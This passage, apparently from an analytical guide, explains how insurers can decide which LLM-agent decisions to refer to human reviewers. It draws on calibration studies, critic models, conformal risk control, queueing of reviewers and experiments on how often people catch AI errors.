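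ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The researchers scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect to score 0.1875.

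Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models. An insurer therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will improve calibration, especially if it moves to a smaller model to save money.

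Stronger models showed a similar spread in a test closer to insurance work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions, three times each, about a synthetic folder of finance and insurance documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Among its answers with stated confidence of 90% or more, the average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.5% and 88.9% of answers right.

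With a threshold of 0.95, an insurer using GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would refer very few of these cases. But a decision that is right 83% of the time has an expected loss of about $68, more than three times the cost of a referral. Correcting the average confidence would not help much, because nearly all the answers, right and wrong, have almost the same confidence score.

The exact figures depend on the grading, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. Across all six models, with the irrelevant documents in the folder, 72% of the answers it marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Under a provisional regrading, this fell to about half. Newer versions of these models exist, and an insurer should run the same comparison on its own cases with whichever model it uses.

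Stated confidence can still help rank cases. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. Research mathematics is very different from underwriting, but the result suggests that a strong model's confidence estimates can help distinguish the hard problems it can solve from those it can't.

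The wording of the prompt that asks for a confidence score also affects calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judged whether generated text was faithful to its source. Prompts that spelled out what each range of confidence means improved calibration for every model. Under those prompts, the newer generation was also better calibrated than the older one.

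Confidence thresholds work least well for small models. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, none larger than 9.7 billion parameters, on 400 synthetic healthcare episodes. Even with a prompt that warned them about missed referrals, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the referrals they should have made. Their average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Tuning a confidence threshold on a separate set of cases did not change any model's behaviour.

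Simple text checks for missing facts, contradictions and danger signs worked better. They reduced missed referrals to between 12% and 24% when combined with stated confidence, and did at least as well without it. But they relied on fixed phrases and caught nothing when the text was reworded to avoid those phrases. One author also decided which actions were correct, and no clinician confirmed them. The study supports checking separately for incomplete and contradictory files instead of expecting a low confidence score to reveal them.

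### Repeating the run or adding a critic

An insurer can also run the agent several times on the same file and use the share of runs that agree as its confidence. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared six confidence signals on eight datasets, sampling ten answers to each question from open-weight models. Agreement between runs was the best signal on seven datasets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. On the eighth, which involved filling in structured records much as an underwriting agent does, agreement scored 0.73. A signal based on the gap in probability between the model's preferred next word and the alternatives scored 0.82 there, but many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities.

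As with unclear policy clauses, the runs can agree and still be wrong. This is especially likely in unfamiliar cases, where the agent may consistently treat a new kind of business as the most similar familiar kind.

A critic is a second model, or a second prompt to the same model, that looks for errors in the agent's work. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested one on 500 commercial underwriting cases, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and critic. The critic compared each stated fact with the application and the guidelines, and the agent then revised its recommendation once. Accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, and from 85% to 93% on complex cases. With the critic, the system would have wrongly accepted 5 risky applicants, down from 18.

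In one example, a restaurant's application stated that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The agent missed the contradiction, but the critic found it. In a separate test with 20 applications from unfamiliar lines of business, the agent referred four to a human on its own and all 20 with the critic.

The critic found 87% of the genuine problems, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. It flagged 45% of all cases, so referring every flagged case would cost the invented insurer $90,000 a month. But most flags led to a revision, and many of the revised decisions would no longer need a referral. To apply the cost rule, the insurer would have to measure accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged cases. For example, 98% of unflagged decisions might be right, and 93% of flagged ones after revision, which is consistent with the overall 96%. The flagged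 cases would then be worth referring to perfect reviewers, but not to reviewers who catch half the errors.

Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds because they used curated cases rather than the messier files insurers receive. A human underwriter also made every final decision in their design, so the study did not test which cases could safely be decided without one.

The critic raised the model cost from $0.29 to $0.55 a case. At $0.29 a run, ten runs of the agent would cost $2.90 a case. For 10,000 applications a month, the nine extra runs would add $26,100, the cost of 1,305 referrals, so an insurer may want to repeat runs only for cases that other signals place near the threshold.

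Using a critic from another company reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it. The six models in Sánchez's test came from six companies and still tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43, or 0.21 under the provisional regrading, where 0 would mean no relationship.

Shared mistakes were also the main problem in Sharma (2026), *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 synthetic payments, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a conventional statistical classifier to judge. The agent could look up transaction details, the classifier's score, connected accounts and similar past payments before answering "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". It got 39 right and 21 wrong, and never escalated. A simple cut-off on the classifier's score would have got 43 right.

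Sharma then added a rule that referred a case when the agent disagreed with a fairly decisive classifier score. It referred two cases, both errors, and left 19 errors among the 58 automated decisions, a residual error of 33%. This result may overstate how well the rule works, since Sharma designed it after seeing the same 60 cases. Referring all eight disagreements would have caught six errors, but the agent and the classifier agreed on the wrong answer in 15 of the other 52 cases.

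The cost rule would have given a better answer even without a signal for individual cases, because the group's 65% accuracy is far below either threshold. With the invented insurer's costs, the 19 uncorrected mistakes would cost $7,600. Referring all 60 cases would cost $1,200 if reviewers caught every error, or $5,400 if they missed half. The agent also wrote a coherent explanation for its wrong verdicts, so a persuasive explanation is no reason to skip a referral.

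### Learning from reviewers' decisions

The fraud agent could look up similar payments, but it had no record of how often its own decisions on them had been right. A separately trained predictor can supply that record by comparing the agent's past decisions with those of human reviewers.

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and judged whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy. Researchers need these labels to select comparable patients for studies. Clinicians had already classified every change for an earlier study, so the team could simulate different ways of choosing patients for review.

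Their method groups similar changes and counts how often clinicians reversed the model's answer in each group. If they checked n answers and reversed e of them, the estimated chance of error is

(e + 4 × prior) / (n + 4),

where the prior is an initial estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that type of change. It counts as much as four checked answers, so it matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have checked 20 of the agent's decisions on bakeries with deep fryers and overturned three, and the prior is 10%. The estimated chance of error is 3.4/24, or about 14%. The agent's confidence is therefore 0.86, and the next such bakery goes to a reviewer.

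For each patient, the method multiplies the confidence scores for all the treatment changes, then refers the patients with the lowest products to clinicians. The completed reviews update the estimates and go into the model's prompt as examples. The researchers compared this with three other ways of choosing patients, all using the same examples, and measured how many patients clinicians had to review to reduce the share of all patients with an uncorrected error to 5%.

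| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the LLM | 62.2% |
| Evidence from clinicians' decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The LLM's stated confidence was of limited use because 96% of its scores were at least 8 out of 10. The clinicians' decisions revealed that its errors were concentrated in a few kinds of treatment change. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors.

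The 5% is a share of all patients, including those clinicians had reviewed. Among the 55.4% they had not reviewed, about 9% still had an error, and this is the figure to compare with residual error at the insurer. The 44.6% also applies only if the team knows when the target has been reached. In practice, the team would rely on the method's own estimate, which fell to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. The true figure was then 2.1%, so the estimate was cautious. With the LLM's stated confidence, the estimate did not reach 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84%.

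This approach handles recognisably new types of case sensibly, because a group with no history starts with low confidence. It fails if the system puts an unusual case in a familiar group. For example, a bakery that stores scooter batteries would inherit the good record of ordinary bakeries unless the grouping accounts for the batteries.

It also depends on reviewers judging independently. If the agent is wrong in 14% of cases but reviewers catch only half its errors, they will overturn only about 7% of its decisions. The predictor will then learn a confidence of 0.93 instead of 0.86, and the insurer may start to automate cases it should refer. Oni and colleagues avoided this problem because their clinicians had made their decisions for an earlier study. An insurer could have some reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer.

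### Guarantees on residual error

Conformal methods use past cases with known answers to set a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. They work with any of the signals above, even a poorly calibrated one, but a poor signal leads to more referrals.

The usual form of conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. This does not guarantee the same accuracy among automated decisions, whose error rate is the residual error. Suppose an insurer referred every application whose set contained both "accept" and "decline", and these were half the total. The referred sets would always contain the right answer, so all the failures, 5% of the total, could fall in the automated half and give it a residual error of 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction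 and aims to control the error rate among accepted answers directly.

Conformal risk control, the method Kotte studies, can do this. The insurer tries thresholds from the strictest down. At each one, it measures the error rate among past cases above the threshold, adds a margin for chance, and stops when the total exceeds its target. For 90% assurance, the simplest margin is the square root of 1.5/n, where n is the number of past cases above the threshold. To meet a 5% target, the insurer could have at most 11 errors in 1,000 such cases, and even with no errors it would need about 600 cases. More refined margins can require fewer cases.

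A 5% target for residual error differs from a 0.95 threshold because the target concerns the average over all automated decisions, while the cost rule applies to each case. In the earlier table, the agent could decide all 8,200 cases and still meet the target, with a residual error of 4.3%, but this would cost $142,000 a month instead of $72,000. Conformal methods suit an insurer that must keep errors below a fixed limit, while the cost rule is better for minimizing total cost.

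Kotte also gives a formula for the minimum referral rate. If the agent is wrong in a share μ of cases and the target is α, the insurer must refer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, however good the agent's signal is. An agent that is wrong 12% of the time needs a referral rate of at least 7.4% to reach a 5% target. The insurer can calculate this minimum before building anything, but a real signal will require more referrals.

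The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Kotte tested this assumption by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. These were severe tests, since the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data. In a milder test, which imitated gradual change by splitting datasets in order, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 trials. Adjusting the threshold after each result reduced the number of misses to one. But this adjustment requires knowing soon afterwards whether each automated decision was right, and an insurer may not find out until a claim arrives.

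Guaranteeing a maximum error rate also doesn't ensure that the agent will decide many cases. As *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out, a system can meet almost any error target by referring nearly everything. The paper examines when it is possible to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum automated share on a changed population. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the exact change in the population could guarantee both in 583, while a version that had to estimate the change could do so in only eight. All the guarantees that either version gave held. When the test moved from questions about encyclopedia articles to questions about news stories, the method gave no guarantee.

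If the invented insurer starts to accept food trucks, its record with bakeries and groceries may not apply to them. It should have people decide the first several hundred applications and compare their decisions with the agent's before setting a threshold for food trucks.

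## Calculating the cost and delay of a referral rate

The threshold and the reserved cases together produce a referral rate, which the institution has to pay for and staff. For N cases a month, the cost is

N × a + N × r × $20 + N × (1 − r) × e × $400,

where a is the agent's cost per case, r is the referral rate and e is the residual error. The terms cover the agent, the referrals and the wrong automated decisions.

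### Cutting the rate from 25% to 10%

Suppose the invented insurer's agent costs $0.55 a case, as Roy and Singh's agent did with its critic, and a referral rate of 25% leaves a residual error of 1%. The insurer is considering a lower threshold, which would cut the referral rate to 10% and automate another 1,500 cases. The table shows the monthly cost if the agent gets 3% or 8% of those additional cases wrong.

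| | 25% referred | 10% referred, 3% of new cases wrong | 10% referred, 8% of new cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $5,500 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Referrals | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrong automated decisions | $30,000 | $48,000 | $78,000 |
| Total | $85,500 | $73,500 | $103,500 |
| Residual error | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Referral costs fall by $30,000, the cost of 75 mistakes. The change therefore saves money only if the agent gets fewer than 5% of the 1,500 newly automated cases wrong. If reviewers catch only half the agent's errors, the limit rises to 10%, because half of those mistakes would have reached customers anyway.

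The residual error can be low even when a change loses money. In the last column it is only 2.2%, but the insurer loses $18,000 a month. The 7,500 cases that the agent already decided keep the average low, so the insurer needs to look at the 1,500 new ones separately. It can do this before changing the threshold by comparing the agent's provisional decisions on these cases with the reviewers' decisions. A small sample may be inconclusive. If the agent got 9 out of 300 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 5.6%.

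An insurer whose rules already send 18% of cases to a person, as in the earlier example, cannot choose a referral rate of 10%. The figures here apply to an insurer whose rules send fewer cases to a person.

### How many reviewers a referral rate needs

At a referral rate of 25%, the 2,500 referrals take 833 hours a month. After meetings, training and leave, a full-time reviewer might have 120 hours a month for reviews. Seven reviewers would have 840 hours, which is just enough in theory, but they would be busy for 99% of those hours. Eight reviewers would be busy for 87% of theirs.

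The difference in waiting time is much larger than these percentages suggest. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s.

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and s is the average time between finished cases when everyone is working. For seven reviewers who take 20 minutes a case, s is 20/7, or about 2.9 minutes. The variability, v, is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. It is 0 if every review takes the same amount of time, and the table assumes it is 1.

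| Referral rate | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 99% | 6 hours |
| 25% | 8 | 87% | 16 minutes |
| 25% | 9 | 77% | 8 minutes |
| 10% | 3 | 93% | 83 minutes |
| 10% | 4 | 69% | 11 minutes |

These waits are in working hours, so at six review hours a day, the seven-person team's average wait is a full working day. The wait rises steeply because of the first part of the formula, ρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 7 for the team of eight and 125 for the team of seven. The formula slightly overstates the wait because it treats the team as one very fast reviewer. A version for eight people working separately gives 12 minutes instead of 16.

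A small team needs a larger share of spare time than a large one to keep waits equally short. When reviewers are busy 93% of the time, a case waits 83 minutes on average with three reviewers but about 31 minutes with eight, because someone in a larger team becomes free more often.

At $20 for 20 minutes, a reviewer who works 120 hours a month costs $7,200. Eight reviewers cost $57,600 a month, more than the $50,000 in the formula, because the insurer also pays for the time they spend waiting for cases. Cutting the referral rate to 10% and keeping four reviewers would save $28,800 a month, but only if the insurer has other work for the other four.

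Wrong automated decisions can also return to the same team as complaints and corrections. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking it, but 15% of tasks come back later and need more than two further hours on average. This brings the average human time per task to 51 minutes. Because an occasional long correction delays every task behind it, waits are still longer than with manual work until the team is about three-quarters busy. An insurer that automates 1,500 more cases saves 500 hours of review, but if 5% of them return and take three hours each, corrections use up 225 of those hours.

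### A surge of unusual cases

A team can clear a backlog only in its spare time. Seven reviewers have about 7 spare hours a month, and eight have 127. Suppose a broker sends the insurer 300 applications from food trucks, and the agent refers them all, adding 100 hours of review. Eight reviewers would need about 16 working days to clear the extra work, and seven would need 15 months.

Review times also tend to vary more for unusual cases. If nine in ten reviews take 10 minutes and the rest take 110, the average is still 20 minutes, but the wait for the team of eight rises from 16 to 27 minutes. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the wait would be 8 minutes. The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently. When they come in bursts, as after a storm, a related approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + v) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. A value of 4 would raise the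 average wait from 16 to 41 minutes.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer skips any draft whose apparent risk of error is too low to justify delaying other cases. When the researchers made risky drafts more common, the cut-off for skipping rose from about 11% to 33%. These figures are predictions that assume a rational reviewer and use parameters the researchers chose, not observations of real staff. Insurers still have reason to watch the catch rate during a surge.

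The insurer could make the threshold depend on the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives such a rule. The system refers a case when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the extra waiting the referral causes. Suppose each hour of waiting costs the invented insurer $1 per case, and eight reviewers have a backlog of 240 cases. They finish 24 an hour, so a new referral waits ten hours and costs at least $30 instead of $20. The threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.925, or lower if the new case also delays later ones.

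Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. In a run of 50,000 steps on the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the simulated experts could finish each referral before the next question arrived, but avoided a large part of the unnecessary cost when they were slower. The simulated experts always answer correctly, and the system is given the exact cost of an hour of waiting, which an insurer would have to estimate.

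A fixed threshold also wastes reviewers' time in quiet periods. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that send some posts to human moderators. With a fixed threshold, borderline posts may overwhelm the moderators in some periods. In others, moderators may have time to spare while the software misjudges posts they could have checked. In simulations, a rule that compared the benefit of review with the current backlog did substantially better than rules that ignored the backlog.

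A moving threshold is harder to adopt for regulated decisions. A bakery's application with a confidence score of 0.93 would go to a human reviewer on a quiet day but be decided automatically after a storm. The insurer would have to explain why it treated two similar applicants differently, and it could not waive referrals that the law requires. It may prefer to keep the threshold fixed and pay for overtime or train staff from other departments to help.

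### Costs outside the review budget

Some cases can miss a legal deadline even when the average wait looks acceptable. With seven reviewers and an average wait of six hours, roughly one referral in 55 (about 45 a month) would wait more than 24 review hours, or four working days. The insurer can move urgent cases to the front of the queue, but the others then wait longer.

Published figures often omit these long waits. US health insurers must now report how long they take to decide prior authorization requests, which ask them to approve treatment in advance. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, covers 14 large insurers. In 2025, their median response time for ordinary requests was about one day, compared with a legal limit of 14 or 15 days depending on the type of plan. The slowest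 insurers had a median of four days. For urgent requests, the median was between half a day and one day, and the limit was 72 hours.

Half of all requests take longer than the median, and insurers do not have to publish the range or break the figures down by type of treatment. In a July 2025 poll that KFF cites, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their access to care in the past two years. An institution that tracks its own queue should report the median, the share of cases close to their deadline, and the age of the oldest case.

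Some applicants will withdraw rather than wait for a review. If the invented insurer makes $150 on each new policy, losing an extra 48 of the 2,500 referred applicants each month (about 2%) costs as much as employing another reviewer. The review budget includes the reviewer's salary but not the lost sales, so a manager who looks only at that budget may keep the team too small.

Delay can also fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants recently moved to the country and have foreign business records that the agent cannot match. The agent refers 600 of them, along with 1,900 of the other 9,000 applicants. If a referral takes two days and an automated decision takes minutes, the newcomers wait an average of 1.2 days and everyone else waits about 0.4. The difference comes entirely from the referral rates, because reviewers treat both groups identically.

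Lowering the threshold would not necessarily help the newcomers, because the agent refers them for missing records rather than low confidence. The insurer might cut its overall referral rate to 10% without shortening their wait. It should compare referral rates and waiting times across groups, then look for a remedy that fits the cause, such as accepting foreign tax returns.

### Referral volumes in practice

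In prior authorization, the choice of referral rule can change the number of reviewers needed by thousands. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). If each review took 20 minutes, as at the invented insurer, the plans would need about 12,200 full-time reviewers to read every request, or about 950 to read only the refusals.

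These counts cover all requests, however the insurer handled them, not cases that an LLM agent referred. They also predate the WISeR trial. KFF suggests that the short response times in the 2025 figures partly reflect AI and electronic systems, but the figures do not separate LLM agents from older software.

A larger review programme may refuse no more cases than a smaller one. In 2024, Elevance's Medicare Advantage plans received 3.0 requests per member and refused 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth's received 1.0 and refused 12.8%. Both therefore refused about 0.13 requests per member. Their members and the treatments they reviewed may have differed, so this does not prove that Elevance's extra reviews were unnecessary. But an institution that sees a similar pattern between two of its own teams should ask what the extra reviews achieve.

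Refusals create further work and delay. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The plans therefore approved about 380,000 requests only after an appeal. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked necessary documents, so not every reversal means that the first decision was careless.

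Outside health care, automation figures imply a referral rate below 25% at The Hartford and about 50% in Allianz's German pet insurance, though The Hartford's rate may result more from fixed rules than from LLMs.

When fraud is rare, even a fairly selective classifier flags mostly honest people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. When a conventional classifier was set to flag about 5% of honest applicants, about 89% of the alerts that simulated analysts decided were honest applications. When it was set to flag about 15%, the share was about 94%. As the classifier flags more applications, each extra alert is less likely to be worth a reviewer's time.

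### Ways to lower the rate

The insurer can start by ranking its reason codes by volume. If the agent records a provisional decision for every referral, the insurer can count how often reviewers change it.

| Reason code | Referrals a month | Decisions changed | Cost of review | Value of changes at $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building type is "other" | 700 | 7 | $14,000 | $2,800 |
| Missing fact | 600 | 120 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
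| Low confidence | 500 | 50 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Large amount | 400 | 12 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| Policy gap | 300 | 60 | $6,000 | $24,000 |

The first row is the obvious place to save, because adding the most common missing building types to the list would remove many of these referrals, provided the policy has a rule for each type. Missing facts also cause many referrals, but reviewing them is worth the money until the insurer finds another way to get the facts. The row for large amounts is misleading because a mistake on a large policy costs far more than $400. One new policy rule might remove dozens of the referrals caused by policy gaps.

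Reviewers may have changed only 7 of the 700 decisions because the agent was right, or because they accepted its answer without opening the file, so the low number doesn't prove that the referrals were unnecessary. Before removing a common reason for referral, the insurer should have someone decide a sample of those cases without seeing the agent's answer.

Tiers of reviewers lower the cost of referrals without changing the referral rate. Suppose junior staff who cost $36 an hour spend eight minutes on each of the 2,500 referrals and settle 1,500, and senior reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the other 1,000. The monthly cost falls from $50,000 to $32,000. But the hardest cases now wait in two queues. A team of only three senior reviewers would be busy 93% of the time, and could not keep up if these cases took 25 minutes each. Bartolucci and Vivo also argue that capacity should be measured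 by the time of the scarce specialists, not the size of the whole department.

Reviewers can work faster on a batch of similar cases because they need to look up the policy only once. But if two shared-kitchen applications arrive each day and reviewers decide them in batches of ten, the first in each batch waits more than four days for the rest to arrive. A reviewer who misreads the policy may also repeat the mistake in all ten cases. Lykouris and Weng warn that a separate queue for every type of case can cause congestion, and propose grouping types that take a similar time to review. An insurer could group cases this way and still let a reviewer pick up any similar cases already waiting.

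If the agent can't find a missing fact in outside sources, it can ask the applicant one question. If that settles 300 of the 600 cases with missing facts, it saves $6,000 and 100 hours a month. The question should not reveal the answer the insurer wants. "What is the floor area of the grocery section?" is better than "Is the grocery section smaller than 5,000 square feet?" because an applicant can guess why the second question matters. Some applicants will not reply, so the agent needs a time limit after which it refers the case. The insurer must also check whether the legal deadline keeps running while the agent waits.

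Health insurers also reduce reviews by exempting doctors and hospitals with a good record. Under these "gold card" programmes, a provider may no longer need approval for some services if the insurer has approved, for example, at least 90% of its past requests. A business insurer could exempt brokers in the same way, but it would still need to check a sample of their applications, because their standards might slip if nobody did. KFF points out that exemptions can lower an insurer's overall approval rate even if its standards stay the same, because the remaining requests come from providers with lower approval rates.

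### When review capacity is fixed

When the cost rule sends reviewers more cases than they can handle and the insurer cannot hire more reviewers, the insurer should first reserve time for the cases that must go to a person. It should spend the remaining time on the cases where review prevents the greatest loss per minute of review. The table assumes that reviewers catch every error.

| Application | Chance that the agent is right | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss avoided | Review time | Loss avoided per minute |
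|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bakery | 0.80 | $100 | $20 | 20 minutes | $1.00 |
| Garage | 0.92 | $400 | $32 | 10 minutes | $3.20 |
| Large warehouse | 0.97 | $4,000 | $120 | 40 minutes | $3.00 |

A system that referred the least certain cases first would start with the bakery, where review helps least. Over hundreds of cases, referring them in the order given by the last column comes close to the best use of the available time. If reviewers miss some errors, the insurer should multiply the expected loss by the share of errors they catch in that kind of case.

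Closeness to a policy limit is also a poor guide to which cases to refer. Lykouris and Weng show that reviewing a type of case that looks safe on average but varies widely can be better than reviewing a borderline but predictable type. For example, a grocery surveyed at 4,990 square feet is close to the limit of 5,000, but a reviewer has little to add because the area is already known.

Reviewers also differ in what they know. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a method called DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) that chooses a particular reviewer for each case. One model estimates the chance that the software is right, and another estimates the chance that each reviewer would be right. An optimization program then chooses the assignments that maximize

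Σ P(i, k) × A(i, k),

where P(i, k) is the estimated chance that decision-maker k gets case i right, and A(i, k) is 1 if k receives the case and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each reviewer receives a set number of cases. The method takes account of costs by giving expensive mistakes more weight when it trains the two models.

The program considers all the cases together because assigning them one at a time can lead to more mistakes. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each have time for one application. Ana has a 99% chance of deciding a bakery's application correctly and a 98% chance with a chemical store's. Ben's chances are 97% and 80%. If the bakery's application arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, Ana takes it and Ben gets the chemical store's, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.21. Giving Ben the bakery's and Ana the chemical store's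 reduces it to 0.05.

The program applies the limits to each batch of cases, such as a day's work. A monthly limit would allow it to give a reviewer 100 cases on Monday and none on Tuesday. The insurer can change the limits every day to account for holidays and sick leave, without retraining the models.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on their bank-account alerts with nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about as much as wrongly rejecting 18 customers. They tried two alert rates and three cost ratios, with 25 variations of each combination. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In five of the six combinations, it significantly outperformed a method that sends each alert to the best analyst with time left. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning alerts at random.

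The test is better evidence on how to share work among reviewers than on how much to automate. The classifier and each of the nine simulated analysts received about a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts decided about 90% of them throughout. The classifier used tables of data, whereas an LLM agent would read case files. At the lowest cost ratio, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking their right and wrong decisions.

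An insurer would also need a long record of each reviewer's work. The model was trained on about 2,900 decisions per analyst, although training required only one analyst's decision on each case. The hypothetical insurer's eight reviewers share 2,500 referrals a month, so collecting 2,900 decisions from each of them would take about nine months. The insurer would also need to know which of those decisions were right.

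The method can treat good reviewers unfairly. If the program keeps giving Ana the hardest applications, her error rate may rise above Ben's even though she is the better reviewer. Alves and colleagues suggest assigning each reviewer some random cases and comparing their performance on those. These cases would also help retrain the model as reviewers gain experience.

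## Whether reviewers catch the agent's errors

The value of a referral depends on how often the reviewer catches the agent's errors and how often the reviewer overturns its correct decisions. Researchers have tested how well online workers, doctors, teachers and people who screen job applicants catch an AI's errors. None of these groups was reviewing an LLM agent's referrals in insurance, lending, health cover or public benefits, so an institution still has to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

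According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), psychologists divide the mistakes people make with automated advice into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system did not flag. A single referral can lead to both. Suppose the agent recommends accepting the bakery but refers it because it cannot tell whether the kitchen has sprinklers. The reviewer might confirm the sprinklers and accept the bakery without noticing the scooter batteries, which the agent never mentioned. Experiments with planted errors mostly measure errors of commission, so they may overstate how much a reviewer would notice in a whole file.

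### Checking extracted values against the source

The closest match to referral work is an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the stated value correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 is a category of emissions.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the errors on ones that LLMs had made with similar tables. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the statements were wrong.

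| What was wrong with the value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Digits confused or made up | 82% |
| Value taken from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value broke a definition in the instructions | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the value with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply a rule shown on every screen, such as the one that a figure must cover the whole company. In insurance, misreading the number of vans resembles the first two kinds, while counting a café's seating area as grocery space resembles the third. Code can catch some misread numbers before a reviewer sees the case, so the remaining errors may be mostly of the third, harder kind.

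Participants also rejected correct values. The value stated for a table from BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognising that it was correct required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Across the seven tables, participants judged 66% to 68% of the values correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by marking every value as wrong.

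These figures allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct values, the two rates that affect a referral threshold. If the four wrong values included one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken definition, participants caught about two-thirds of the errors. Given their overall accuracy, they would then have rejected about a third of the correct values, mostly because of BlackBerry. Excluding BlackBerry, they would have rejected about 10%. If the invented insurer's reviewers caught two-thirds of the agent's errors and overturned 10% of its correct decisions, the referral threshold would fall from 0.95 to about 0.80.

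Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the right value whenever they marked one wrong. Those participants made fewer corrections, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. The researchers describe this as lower engagement, but accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%) and no different once they adjusted for participants' characteristics.

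The effect of such a requirement at an insurer would depend on how many of the agent's recommendations are wrong. Suppose it lowered both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturning by five percentage points. In 1,000 referrals with 100 wrong recommendations, reviewers would miss five more errors but overturn 45 fewer correct recommendations. If most of the recommendations were wrong, as in the experiment, the requirement would cause more errors than it prevented.

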